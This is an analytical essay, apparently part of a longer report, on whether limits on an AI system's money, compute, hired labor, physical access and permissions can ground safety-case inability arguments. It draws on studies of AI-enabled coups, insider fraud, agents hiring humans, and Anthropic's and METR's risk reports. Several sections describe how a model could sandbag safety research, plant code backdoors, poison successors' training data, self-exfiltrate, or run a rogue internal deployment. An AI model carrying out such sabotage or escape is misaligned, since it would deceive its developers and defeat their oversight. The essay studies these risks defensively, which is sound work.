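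Together, these trials are decent evidence that models in late 2026 are poor at starting small honest businesses quickly. They are much weaker evidence that a model could not obtain $100,000, because other work it can do may pay far better than running a small shop. OpenAI has reported that Astra can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems, and people pay for such flaws. To put a credible upper limit on how much money a model could obtain, a developer would have to test the most lucrative work the model can do, including work that no company would want its model to do.

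### How a ceiling goes out of date

Even a good estimate describes one system at one time. The system may later become better able to obtain money, and the harm may become cheaper to cause.

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, a US research organization, models a related problem in which actors weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. After a frontier developer has shown that a capability is possible, others can usually reproduce it more and more cheaply as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and know-how spreads. More actors then find the capability worth buying, and the gap widens between the number who want it and the number a government will tolerate. Eventually the government may be unable to sustain the work of enforcing its limits, so controls can weaken even if nobody changes the policy. Export controls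 and rules on cloud access raise the cost again, but they delay the capability's spread rather than containing it permanently.

Sytsma's actors are people and organizations trying to acquire AI, whereas an acquisition-based claim concerns an AI trying to acquire resources. The arithmetic carries over all the same. If the cost of the cheapest route falls from c by a factor of a each year and the system's ceiling rises from R by a factor of b, the margin disappears after

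t = ln(c ÷ R) ÷ ln(a × b) years

If the cost c is $10 million and the ceiling R is $100,000, the margin is a factor of 100. If the cost halves every year and the ceiling stays fixed, the margin lasts 6.6 years. If the cost falls to a third each year while the ceiling doubles, it lasts 2.6 years. These rates are invented, but some real costs have fallen faster. Puri found that the model size needed to reach a particular benchmark score fell about tenfold in a year. He also noted that GPT-4 cost $120 per million output tokens in early 2023, while GPT-4.1 performs comparably on many benchmarks at about a fifteenth of that price.

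But a developer should apply such rates only to the costs they describe, not to the whole cost of a route. Suppose $9 million of the $10 million pays for AI work and $1 million pays for laboratory equipment. If the price of AI work halves every year and the price of equipment stays the same, the total falls to $5.5 million after one year and $2.1 million after three, but never below $1 million. A ceiling of $100,000 would then keep a tenfold margin as long as the system could not earn more and nobody found a way around the equipment.

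This fits Sytsma's advice to use the time gained from controls to protect the inputs that turn an AI capability into a harm, since these may stay scarce after models become cheap. It also suggests that safety cases should give every ceiling an expiry date and break down the cost of each route, so that readers can see which part makes the route expensive and how fast that part is getting cheaper.

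### Compute

Compute can be a threshold input. Suppose a harmful plan requires training a new frontier model on 10,000 AI chips for 90 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $43 million. A system that can spend at most $100,000 could rent 50,000 chip-hours, or roughly 70 chips for a month. The run costs more than 400 times the system's spending limit, so the plan is out of reach.

Plans that only require running an existing model are much cheaper. Puri estimated how much compute one actor would need to run disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns with models of fewer than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Models of this size increasingly run on inexpensive hardware.

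Puri used real campaigns of each kind to set a realistic size for the simulated ones. He divided each campaign into the text, images and audio that someone would have to generate. He then ran each kind of task on a V100, an older Nvidia data-center chip, and measured the processing speed and memory bandwidth it required. Some quantities were uncertain, such as the length of a post, the resolution of an image or the size of the model, so he varied them at random over many simulations to get a range for each campaign.

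A single V100 or a single Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip, could handle a large part of each range. Ten V100s together exceeded the upper estimate for every campaign, and Puri notes that such a cluster could be bought on eBay for a few thousand dollars. A ceiling of $100,000 would be far too high to exclude these campaigns.

Lowering the ceiling would not help much, because ordinary work needs more compute than the campaigns do. Puri made the same measurements for five legitimate workloads:

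- recognizing objects for self-driving vehicles
- predicting the structure of proteins
- transcribing customers' calls
- training a spam filter
- training a recommendation system

Each required more compute than any of the harmful campaigns. An actor could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content with the compute used for a single academic experiment. Puri concludes that a regulatory compute limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would also stop a great deal of business and research. The comparison is also a problem for an inability argument, because a company that uses an agent for protein research has probably already given it more compute than any of these campaigns would take.

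Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models this small can carry out the campaigns successfully, though he expects them to be able to soon. A campaign also requires more than generated material, such as accounts to post from or victims' phone numbers to call. His figures show that compute is unlikely to be the limiting input, but they do not give the full cost of a campaign.

Most of these campaigns would also fall well short of catastrophe on their own. They are mainly proportional harms, and a compute ceiling might still limit their size. Puri grants this but doubts that scale is a good guide to impact. His example is the automated campaign around the Brexit referendum, which consisted of about 50,000 to 100,000 posts. At 50 tokens each, 100,000 posts would come to 5 million tokens, or about $40 at the GPT-4.1 price implied by Puri's comparison.

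A model might not have to obtain even the $40, because a deployed model already runs on compute that someone else pays for, whether a user with a subscription or a company with a cloud account. A test of how much compute the model could buy does not measure this supplied compute. A developer who wants to limit a system's total compute has to add what its users and operators supply to what it could acquire.

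Compute that customers pay for weakens the resource limit much more for plans made up of many small tasks, such as writing messages or searching for software flaws, than for training a new frontier model. A thousand customers may together pay for many chips, but a model that answers each customer separately cannot easily use those chips for one large training run, which needs many chips exchanging data continuously. A model working inside an AI company may be close to clusters that could train a frontier model, but what it could do with them depends on its permissions rather than its budget.

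### Human labor

Some harms have required many people to cooperate. The clearest case is a coup, which fails if soldiers refuse their orders, officials stop working or someone warns the government in time.

This kind of labor is hard to buy because it takes many people. If each person who learns of a plot has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 90% with five plotters and about 13% with 100. Higher pay may persuade more people to join, but every recruit adds another chance of exposure, so a rich plotter can still run short of willing people.

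*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to one person. The leader of an AI project could build systems with hidden loyalties, such as military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. Or a few senior people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons development until they were strong enough to take over. A very small group, or even one person, might then seize power in an established democracy.

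If they are right, a limit on how many people an AI could hire would not rule out a coup. The plotters would no longer need those people, and the AI would not have to hire anyone or earn money, because its operators would have put it to work themselves. The limiting input would become a privileged position with the authority to decide which systems an army or ministry uses and whose orders those systems follow.

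The argument makes the demanding assumption that AI can do nearly all the work a coup requires. Planning, administration and surveillance are largely information work, and progress in AI agents makes it easier to imagine replacing the people who do it. But someone also has to occupy buildings and face crowds, and until robots can do this in large numbers, a plotter needs soldiers who are willing to. Replacing the army with AI systems is also risky for the plotter, because it removes people who could have helped control those systems. If the systems have aims of their own, they may take power for themselves.

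AI systems might also refuse to take part, as soldiers sometimes have. Developers could train them to obey the law, and Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules against such misuse and audits for secret loyalties. These precautions are sensible, but they affect what a system is willing to do, so they cannot support an inability argument.

For less dramatic harms, too, AI can already do part of the work that once required a team. The agents in Make Me a Million-Bench could create more agents and divide up a task among them without hiring anyone. A shortage of people still limits the tasks that a model can't do, but for the rest it matters only if there is also too little compute to run copies of the model.

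Some of those tasks are ordinary jobs, and models have begun to recruit for them. Fortune (2026) reports that an AI agent at Andon Labs' café advertised for a barista, screened résumés, interviewed applicants by phone and made job offers. An agent called Luna hired two full-time workers at the company's San Francisco store. Andon Labs supplied the business in both cases, and at the store it is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay, so neither case shows that a model could recruit a workforce by itself. In Project Vend, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, and a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone and that the pay was below California's minimum wage.

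A courier or technician who performs one innocent-looking step of a harmful plan may not need to know or share the employer's aims, and such work is limited mostly by money. A plan needs willing accomplices when it involves people who would recognize what they were doing, such as soldiers ordered to arrest the members of a parliament or officials asked to certify a false election result.

For these tasks, a developer would need evidence about how many people a model could persuade to help knowingly, and how many of them would keep quiet. A limit in dollars or working hours measures neither. The trials with shops and cafés do not provide this evidence, because the people hired in them had all agreed to do a normal job.

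## Harms limited by physical access and controlled materials

Physical access is the ability to reach a place, machine or material, and to stay with it long enough to do what a plan requires. It is different from having money, since a low-paid cleaner may walk through a power station's control room every night, while guards would turn away a wealthy stranger.

A harm is access-gated when its limiting input is physical access or a privileged position. Money can buy a good deal of access, since anyone can rent a warehouse, buy a drone or take a train to a city center. But the law allows only approved organizations to hold certain materials, and some owners will not sell at any price.

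### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains its chain reaction. Even a perfect explanation of the physics from a model would not provide this material. Neither would a large amount of money, because nobody lawfully sells weapons-grade material to private buyers.

An actor could carry out a nuclear attack in broadly three ways. It could take fissile material from a government that holds some. It could produce the material itself, which requires industrial facilities that only states, or companies under their supervision, have built. Or it could gain control of a finished weapon, perhaps by deceiving the people who command it.

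An acquisition-based claim works well against the production route. If the plant costs at least $1 billion and a system could obtain at most $100,000, the system is short by a factor of at least 10,000. The claim is much less useful against theft, because a thief does not pay what the material cost to make. Guards and locks have to stop the thief, however much money the thief has. The claim is no help at all with finished weapons, which governments have already paid for.

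A developer may count physical security and controls on materials in an inability argument, because they would exist whatever the developer did. But testing the model does not measure how well these safeguards work. Governments hold that evidence and keep much of it secret.

### RAND's extinction scenarios

In 2025, three RAND researchers looked for a way AI could cause human extinction. Their leader, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team tried to disprove their hypothesis that no scenario could be described in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, which is also the question in an inability argument, and set aside whether it would want to.

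Even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads, it would probably not cause human extinction. People are so numerous and widely spread that there are not enough warheads to kill everyone.

To start a nuclear war, an AI would need access to the weapons or influence over the people who control them. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists the three possibilities in RAND's report. A government might build AI into its nuclear decisions, an AI might deceive the decision-makers, or it might take control without authorization. In the last case, the researchers expected the AI to act through computer systems rather than reach the weapons physically. None of the three requires the AI to buy anything expensive.

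The second scenario was a pandemic. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. The key limitation, according to Vermeer, is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find another way to kill them.

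Physical access limits that last step. The earlier steps also require laboratories and scarce expertise, and the AI would need human help or generally capable robots to take any physical action. The researchers could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk and did not rule it out.

The third scenario was deliberately heating the planet with greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons would be enough, less than the mass of plastic people produce in a year. The researchers considered this a true extinction threat but were unsure how AI would be instrumental in it.

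The main limits here are the scale of manufacturing and the difficulty of hiding it from international monitors. Even at an assumed price of $1 per kilogram, 300 megatons would cost $300 billion, far more than a current model could plausibly earn. This limit on earnings would stop an AI that had to pay for production, but not one that secretly took over someone else's factories.

Across the three scenarios, the team identified four things an AI would need:

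- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the key physical systems, such as the means to launch weapons or manufacture chemicals
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions
- the ability to keep going without human maintainers

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. Money might help with the second and third, but none of the requirements is itself financial.

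The study gives only limited reassurance for a safety case because extinction is such a high bar. Clymer and colleagues put the threshold for catastrophe at thousands of deaths, and a single nuclear weapon could kill more people than that. The difficulty of reaching isolated communities is an obstacle to extinction, but it would not prevent a million deaths elsewhere. A developer can therefore rely only on obstacles that come early in each scenario, such as getting into a launch system or a laboratory.

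The Existential Risk Observatory made a related objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), arguing that an AI that wanted control would not have to kill everyone first. The group points out that the Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's 9 million. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could bomb more cities. The death toll shows that little violence may be needed to force a surrender, but it doesn't show how much physical power the attacker needs to make its threats believable.

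The group also complains that RAND examined only three routes and gave no reason why an advanced AI would keep to them. A developer's list of routes is open to the same criticism.

### The remote-worker assumption

Many assessments of AI risk assume that a model can act only through a computer. Karnofsky (2024) makes this assumption in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, where he imagines future AI systems interacting with the world as a remote worker would. They can hold conversations, write code, make plans and use the internet, but cannot do tasks that depend on physical presence or personal relationships. In cyber operations, for example, he considers AI systems that find and exploit software flaws, but not ones that act as in-person spies.

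Karnofsky was choosing "tripwires", capabilities that should trigger burdensome precautions, and he wanted to concentrate on those that might appear relatively soon. His assumption about what a remote worker can do suits that purpose, and if it is wrong, someone can add the missing tripwire later. The assumption is riskier in an inability argument, because the developer removes a route to harm from the list for every action assumed to be impossible. A mistake there would lead the developer to declare a dangerous system safe.

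The assumption does not exclude even the physical harms in Karnofsky's own list. One of his tripwires is the ability to advise a nonexpert on producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The user does the physical work, so the model doesn't need a body. A model acting for itself can also get around the assumption by operating equipment over a network or hiring people.

### Equipment on a network

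If a dam's sluice gate is opened by turning a wheel, an intruder has to get past the fence to reach it. If the operator adds a motor and a network connection, an intruder with an account on the control system can open the gate from another country. The fence is still there, but the limiting input for the remote route is the account's permissions.

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) worry about the same change on a much larger scale. Millions of robots, counting drones and self-driving cars, are already in use, and their digital components may be open to hacking. An attacker who found a flaw common to many of them might need only one software update to control them all. In the most severe scenario, a hostile state or a misaligned AI uses hijacked vehicles and drones to attack the fuel storage around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while others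 block the roads and railways.

That fleet would be very expensive to buy, but the attacker doesn't have to buy it because its owners have already paid for it. A developer who set c, the lowest cost of any route, by adding up the vehicles' prices would greatly overestimate the margin of safety.

There are good reasons not to treat every connected machine as an open route to harm, however. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI would have to get much better at several things before it could cause such a disaster, including gaining access to real-world systems. The worst robot scenarios also depend on machines that are more mobile and dexterous than most are now. And a hijacked machine can do only what its hardware allows. Someone who takes over a sluice gate can use it to flood a valley, but not to fetch a package from a vault. This is why Vermeer and colleagues recommend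 specialized robots over general-purpose ones.

An owner can also restore the physical limit, for example by making the sluice gate's motor run only while someone on site holds down a switch. The account alone is then no longer enough to operate the gate. A developer who wants to rely on physical access therefore has to find out how the particular equipment works, because a fence around it is not sufficient evidence that operating it requires being on site.

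### People hired by AI agents

AI safety researchers have long warned that a system without a body could pay people to act for it. RentAHuman, a marketplace for this that has existed since February 2026, advertises more than 787,000 profiles of people available for hire. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) explains that AI agents can use the site directly through software to post tasks, pick workers and pay them.

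Some of the jobs are very odd. In *Hire a human*, Pérez Colomé (2026) describes one in Porto that paid €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and recording a video. Someone did the job, though the listing gave no reason for it. In Budapest, an artist testing the site paid someone $70 to hold up a sign for two hours.

It is hard to tell how many of the customers are AI agents. The site's founder told Pérez Colomé that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026) examined listings from May 31, nearly all of them on RentAHuman. Of the 779 in the analysis, 676 were labeled "human" and 72 were labeled as an agent or bot.

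But the labels are weak evidence of who posted a listing. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 listings from the site's first weeks and found that 99 had arrived through software channels instead of the ordinary web page. All 99 were labeled "human". Some may have come from people using software, but a worker has no reliable way to know.

In at least a few cases, an agent seems to have arranged physical work. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* mentions one that was helping to run a convention, noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. Mehta and Deshkumar found a listing from an account called "Clawdia" for delivering an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. They could not rule out that a human was behind it.

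The market is still small and unreliable. A WIRED reporter offered himself for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. This suggests that a system trying to hire people would have plenty of applicants. At the median price in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample, $25 per worker, a system with $100,000 could pay for 4,000 tasks. Most of the listed tasks could be done remotely, so on-site work may cost more, but even at the Budapest rate the same budget would pay for about 1,400 two-hour jobs.

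The remote-worker assumption fails for ordinary physical tasks, even under any realistic spending limit. The Existential Risk Observatory argued against RAND that an AI could hire people instead of waiting for capable robots, but RAND's report, as The Sociable quotes it, already allowed for human assistance. The harder question is what kind of access the hired people have.

Most people the system could hire can go only where the public can go. They can photograph a building or deliver a parcel, but they cannot enter a weapons store. To reach restricted places, the system would have to hire someone who already has access. The Debrief notes that a small group of scientists has joined RentAHuman to offer specialized skills, and a working scientist may well have a key to a laboratory. But a scientist is also more likely to recognize a dangerous request and has a career to lose. The system would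 then need a knowing accomplice, who is much harder to find than a worker for a simple task such as walking in circles for €9.

Mehta and Deshkumar point out that a system could divide a job among workers who never meet, so that none of them sees the purpose. This works less well for controlled materials, because a supplier that checks its customers will ask who is buying and whether they have a license. No legal system recognizes an AI as a person, according to JURIST, so an AI could not hold the license itself. It would have to act through a person or company that could pass the check.

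### What a ceiling on money adds

When access is for sale, a limit on a system's money also limits how much access it can buy. If a plan requires renting 500 sites at $2,000 each, it costs $1 million, and a system with at most $100,000 can rent at most 50. The harm is then resource-gated, and the developer can treat the access like any other purchase.

When a law or a guard controls access, a ceiling on the system's funds adds little protection. Suppose a storage site stops 999 of every 1,000 intruders and each attempt costs $3,000. Reducing the system's possible funds from $10 million to $100,000 would cut the number of attempts it could pay for from about 3,300 to 33, but would not change each attempt's chance of success. The smaller number of attempts would also matter little, because the site would presumably improve its security after the first few. The developer therefore has to show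 that the site is secure, which a test of how much money the model can earn does not do.

Money might still matter if it can be exchanged for other inputs, such as a guard's cooperation or a false license. Some users who ask a model for help need neither, such as an employee of the storage site, who can already get past the guards who would stop a courier hired by the model.

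## Harms limited by a privileged position

An employee who can walk past the guards at a storage site holds a privileged position, but many privileged positions don't involve getting past guards. A payroll clerk can add a name to the payroll, a network administrator can delete a company's files, and a minister's adviser decides which papers the minister reads.

There are two ways to get into such a position. Someone entitled to do so may grant the access, usually so that the holder can do a job. Otherwise the actor has to gain it, for example by stealing a password or deceiving the person who hands out accounts. Permissions form a list rather than an amount, so a route that depends on them is open if

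required permissions ⊆ granted permissions ∪ gained permissions

To follow a route to harm, a system needs every permission the route requires, whether someone granted it or the system gained it. A claim that the system cannot acquire resources or access can at best limit the permissions it gains. If the granted permissions already cover the route, the claim does not rule it out, even if the system could not earn any money or obtain another password.

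### What human insiders needed

Dishonest employees often end up in court, so there is a fair amount of evidence about what people do with granted access. Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues examined 23 incidents in US banking and finance between 1996 and 2002, involving 26 current or former insiders, in *Insider Threat Study* (2004). The study was a joint project of the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security center at Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers read investigative reports and court records, interviewed investigators and company representatives, and answered several hundred questions about each case. Fifteen of the incidents were frauds, four were thefts of intellectual property and four were sabotage.

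In one of the frauds, two credit union employees altered credit reports for people who paid them. Updating credit reports was part of their job, so they already had all the access they needed. The losses came to more than $215,000. Most of the incidents took similarly little technical skill:

- In 87% of incidents, the insiders used simple, legitimate commands.
- In 78%, they were authorized users with active accounts at the time.
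- In 9%, they used a script or program.
- Of the 26 insiders, 23% had technical jobs and 17% had administrator rights.

The researchers found no evidence that any of the insiders had scanned computer systems for weaknesses beforehand.

An insider's position was usually enough to steal from a system, but sabotaging one seems to have taken skill as well. All four sabotage incidents involved technical staff. One employee left behind code that deleted 10 billion files on more than 1,300 servers, and repairs cost the company about $3 million.

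The largest loss came from a currency trader who falsified his bank's records to make himself look like a star. He lost the bank more than $600 million, or over $1 billion in 2026 dollars, which is roughly where losses would start to count as catastrophic in a safety case. He could lose that much because his job let him trade with the bank's money. A test of how much he could earn or borrow by himself would have produced a far smaller figure.

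These percentages come from a small and unusual sample. Randazzo and colleagues could study only incidents that had reached the press, the courts or the Secret Service, and companies often keep such incidents quiet. More skillful insiders may have escaped notice, which would make insiders look less technical than they are. The study also covered only insiders, so it shows how little they needed beyond their position but not how outsiders with the same skills would have fared.

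*Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up with the same main title, examined 80 more recent fraud cases, 67 involving insiders and 13 involving only outsiders. In 57 of the 80, the offender relied on authorized access or got around a normal process by non-technical means. Only six offenders had technical jobs, and four of those six needed no technical method. Only 16% of the frauds involved collusion, so a lack of helpers was rarely an obstacle either. Nearly all the insider cases ended in a conviction, and Cummings and colleagues warn that selecting cases this way makes the findings hard to generalize.

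The loss depended partly on the perpetrator's position. Frauds by managers cost $200,105 on average, compared with $112,188 for other employees. But frauds by accountants who were not managers cost $472,096 on average, which suggests that access to the accounts mattered more than rank. The 13 outsiders show that people with no position may also be able to commit fraud, so a safety case would have to address both insiders and outsiders.

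Insiders can still have access after the reason for granting it has ended. One credit union in the 2004 study dismissed a system administrator but left his remote access working, and he disabled its system for three days. Insiders can also use their place in the office and on the network to gain access that their employers didn't give them. In about a quarter of the 2004 incidents, they went beyond their own accounts, for instance by using a colleague's.

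### AI systems with granted access

Like an employee, an AI agent that works for a company needs permissions to do its job, and the company grants them. Stix and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet understand well enough how a system's capabilities and inclinations contribute to loss of control, so decision-makers should concentrate on three external factors when judging how dangerous it is. These are the system's affordances, its permissions and its deployment context, which combines what the system is for with the environment in which it runs.

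An assessor applying the framework first decides whether the context is a high-stakes one, such as critical national infrastructure, the military or AI research, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. For each affordance, the assessor asks whether the task requires it and what else the system could do with it. The assessor then cuts permissions to the minimum the task needs and weighs the benefits of reduced human oversight against the risks.

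Suppose a hospital uses an agent to order supplies. The stakes could be high, especially if the ordering system connects to the pharmacy's. The agent needs access to the purchasing system but not to patients' records. The access that lets it order bandages also lets it order a year's supply of the wrong drug or cancel every delivery. A daily spending limit would prevent the excessive order but not the cancellations. The agent can already leave a ward without supplies, even if it scores zero on a test of its ability to make money.

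The framework therefore covers what an acquisition test leaves out. But a developer who relies on restricted permissions is making a control argument, not an inability argument, and the developer of a general-purpose model often does not choose the permissions. In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic (2025) acknowledges that customers can connect Claude to any powerful affordances they like and will not always be open about them. The organization that deploys the system is much better placed to draw up the list.

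Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to put AI systems into higher-stakes settings with broader permissions. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability" unless people manage this carefully. In that state, advanced systems have, or could independently acquire, enough access, resources and capabilities to cause loss of control once triggered, which might happen through misaligned goals or an ordinary malfunction. The argument is theoretical, and they do not estimate how likely any particular scenario is. Their definition is more complete than an acquisition-based claim in that it includes the access a system already has as well as the access it could obtain.

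### Anthropic's nine pathways

The pilot report lets readers check how many of a developer's own worries depend on acquiring anything. Anthropic produced it as practice for possible future obligations under its safety policy, according to the announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report covers Claude Opus 4, one of the company's leading models in the summer of 2025. METR (2025), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an unredacted version.

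Anthropic defines sabotage risk as the risk of misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes. It judged this risk to be "very low, but not completely negligible". Each of the nine pathways it examined would make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by undermining the research meant to keep future models safe, but none is a catastrophe in itself.

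Most of the nine take place inside Anthropic. The company reasons that its models will probably receive many of the most powerful affordances there first, and that large amounts of compute are easiest to obtain there. So in most cases the model already has its privileged position before it does anything wrong.

Anthropic rates each pathway by how often the model would have to misbehave (frequency) and how difficult the hardest actions would be (complexity). It does not sort the pathways by whether resources, access or skill limits them, but its descriptions give enough detail to do so.

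| Pathway | Frequency | Complexity | What limits a model like Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | High | Low | Position: how much research people leave to it |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low | High | Skill |
| Code backdoors for future models | Low | High | Skill |
| Poisoning future models' training data | Moderate | Moderate | Skill, and how much of the data it handles |
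| Leaks that harm the developer | Low | Low | Almost nothing |
| Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation | Low | High | Skill to get out, then money and compute |
| Persistent rogue internal deployment | Moderate | High | Disputed: position, skill or compute |
| Research sabotage at other AI developers | Varied | Varied | Position |
| Decision sabotage in major governments | High | Moderate | Position |

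In diffuse sandbagging, a model repeatedly does safety research slightly badly on purpose. This requires no money and little skill, so the harm depends on how much of the research people leave to the model. In 2025, no critical part of Anthropic's research commonly ran on Claude alone. The company thought selective sandbagging was unlikely to more than triple the time needed to carry out a particular experiment or build a safeguard. It also expected to depend more on AI over time. Each time it delegates more work, the potential harm grows, even if the model doesn't change.

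In targeted sabotage, the model would mislead the researchers through a few well-chosen actions. It already has access to the experiments, but Opus 4 would have lacked the skill to recognize the rare opportunities that matter and use them without being caught. Anthropic found it unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work and poor at hiding what it was doing, and a larger budget would not have helped with either problem.

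**Code backdoors.** A model that writes a company's software could leave hidden weaknesses in it for later models to use. The company has again given the model its position, so the obstacle is skill, because the weakness must be easy for a later model to find but hard for people to notice. An outsider would need the same skill and would also lack the position.

A model that writes or edits training data could poison it to try to give its successors goals of its own choosing. Balesni and colleagues' hypothetical dataset agent attacked a later model this way. One conversation would not produce enough data, so the model would have to act consistently across many. Its success would depend on how well it hid the changes and what share of the data passed through it.

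In a leak, the model would publish internal messages, code or technical methods on the open internet. Anthropic says that leaking information Opus 4 could already reach would take little sophistication or sustained effort. It would also take no hired help and almost no money, so limiting the model's resources could not prevent it. Anthropic considered leaks the least well mitigated of the nine and the most likely to cause a significant incident.

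Leaking trade secrets is the pathway furthest from catastrophe. It would damage Anthropic's competitive position, which makes a catastrophe more likely only if the company's work reduces the risk from AI on balance. Anthropic assumes that it does, but a reader who doubts this could drop the pathway. It is still a clear example of a harm that position alone makes possible, because leaking something more dangerous would take just as few resources.

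**Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation.** The model copies its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to an outside server, where it runs by itself and buys or steals more compute. Its position and skill determine whether it can get out, but it must then acquire resources to keep running, because nobody outside supplies it with chips. An acquisition-based claim fits this pathway better than the other eight, because the operation would end if the model could not obtain enough compute.

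Anthropic judged that this pathway had less potential than most others to lead to catastrophic or irreversible harm, even if Claude escaped, secured compute and kept an operation going. It added that catching a model attempting to escape might reduce risk by more than a successful escape would increase it. An acquisition-based claim would therefore have been most useful against one of the pathways that concerned Anthropic least.

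The blogger thezvi disputes a later version of this judgment, about an unreleased Anthropic model called Model 2, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He sees no reason to presume that the model's escape would not be quite bad, and calls the company's argument hand-wavy. Neither side offers a measurement. The low rating is more convincing for Opus 4, which would have struggled to fund itself, than for a model that can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems. Such a model could do a lot of damage from outside the company, and could probably obtain compute more easily.

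Another AI company might use Claude in its own research, which Claude could then sabotage as it could Anthropic's. Anthropic did not expect rivals to give its models broad access to sensitive work, partly because its terms forbid using them to develop competing frontier models. Claude's lack of access limits this harm, but a rival could grant that access if it decided to rely on Claude.

A model committing decision sabotage in a government would slant the information that reaches important officials to serve its own interests. It would have to do this at nearly every opportunity, so the government would first have to adopt it extremely widely. Anthropic found governments' caution about new technology strongly reassuring, but it also thought that governments accounted for a large majority of the risk outside Anthropic. The model's ability to earn money doesn't matter here either, because a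 government that wants more AI advice will pay for it.

Much of Anthropic's case for low risk does not depend on the model's inability to cause harm. For all nine pathways, Anthropic counts the model's apparent lack of dangerous goals as at least a moderate reason to think the risk is low. It gives comparable direct weight to limits on the model's abilities for only two, self-exfiltration and rogue internal deployment. Weak abilities help indirectly with others, since a clumsy model is easier to catch.

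### Rogue internal deployment

In a persistent rogue internal deployment, the model sets up a copy of itself that runs unmonitored on the developer's systems for a sustained period. In Anthropic's account, the copy could have its own AI chips or be a program with privileged access to a model that is already running.

It is debatable whether this harm is resource-gated. An acquisition-based claim covers compute as well as money, and a model that takes over more than 500 of its developer's chips has obtained compute. But the developer has already bought the chips, so the model needs the ability to use them. It could run there with full administrator rights and no money, but not with unlimited money and no way to start a program on the company's systems. The version with privileged access to a running model does not require the model to have chips of its own.

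By this test, the harm is access-gated in both versions, but the compute still counts toward what the system could obtain. At $2 per chip-hour, 500 chips running for 30 days are worth $720,000. A developer who had measured the model's earnings and set a ceiling of $100,000 would be wrong by a factor of about seven, even though the model had earned nothing. An accurate ceiling would have to include compute the model could take as well as compute it could rent. How much it could take depends on the particular company's internal permissions, which a simulated business does not reproduce.

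The best evidence on how close models are to this comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR defined a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It asked whether the companies' agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start one. Means are the harmful actions that agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards.

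METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected the robustness they could plausibly achieve to increase substantially in the following months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

No input clearly limited a small deployment, because the companies had supplied the privileged position and the compute, and the agents plausibly had enough skill to misuse them. For a robust deployment, the agents seem to have lacked mainly skill. A developer could not have ruled out either kind of deployment by showing that the agents were bad at earning money.

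This finding is less reassuring than Anthropic's from the previous year, when the company expected Opus 4's weak abilities to make it hard for the model to launch a rogue deployment or achieve much with one. The two findings do not directly contradict each other, because Anthropic was considering an older model and deployments that lasted more than a few days, while METR's small deployments need not last that long. Even so, a developer who relied on Anthropic's earlier judgment in 2026 would have been relying on an ability limit that had probably weakened a good deal.

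"Plausibly" is a cautious word, and METR acknowledged weaknesses in the exercise. Companies could withdraw silently before approving the release of their information, and they could have details redacted or anonymized. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. These conditions seem more likely to have made the published findings too reassuring than too alarming.

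### The 2026 risk reports

Anthropic's later reports defined the threat partly by the access a model has been given. In February 2026, Anthropic defined sabotage as a model "with access to powerful affordances within an organization" using them to tamper with that organization's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. Anthropic had dropped leaks from its list of pathways, leaving eight. It rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible", based mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model.

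The February report also describes two situations to show what the likelihood of sabotage depends on. Serious harm is very unlikely if models cannot reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely review everything the models do. It becomes highly plausible if models routinely do significant technical work with very little oversight, as senior technical employees do. The two situations differ partly in the models' skill and partly in how much they are trusted, so a company could move from the first to the second without its models acquiring anything for themselves.

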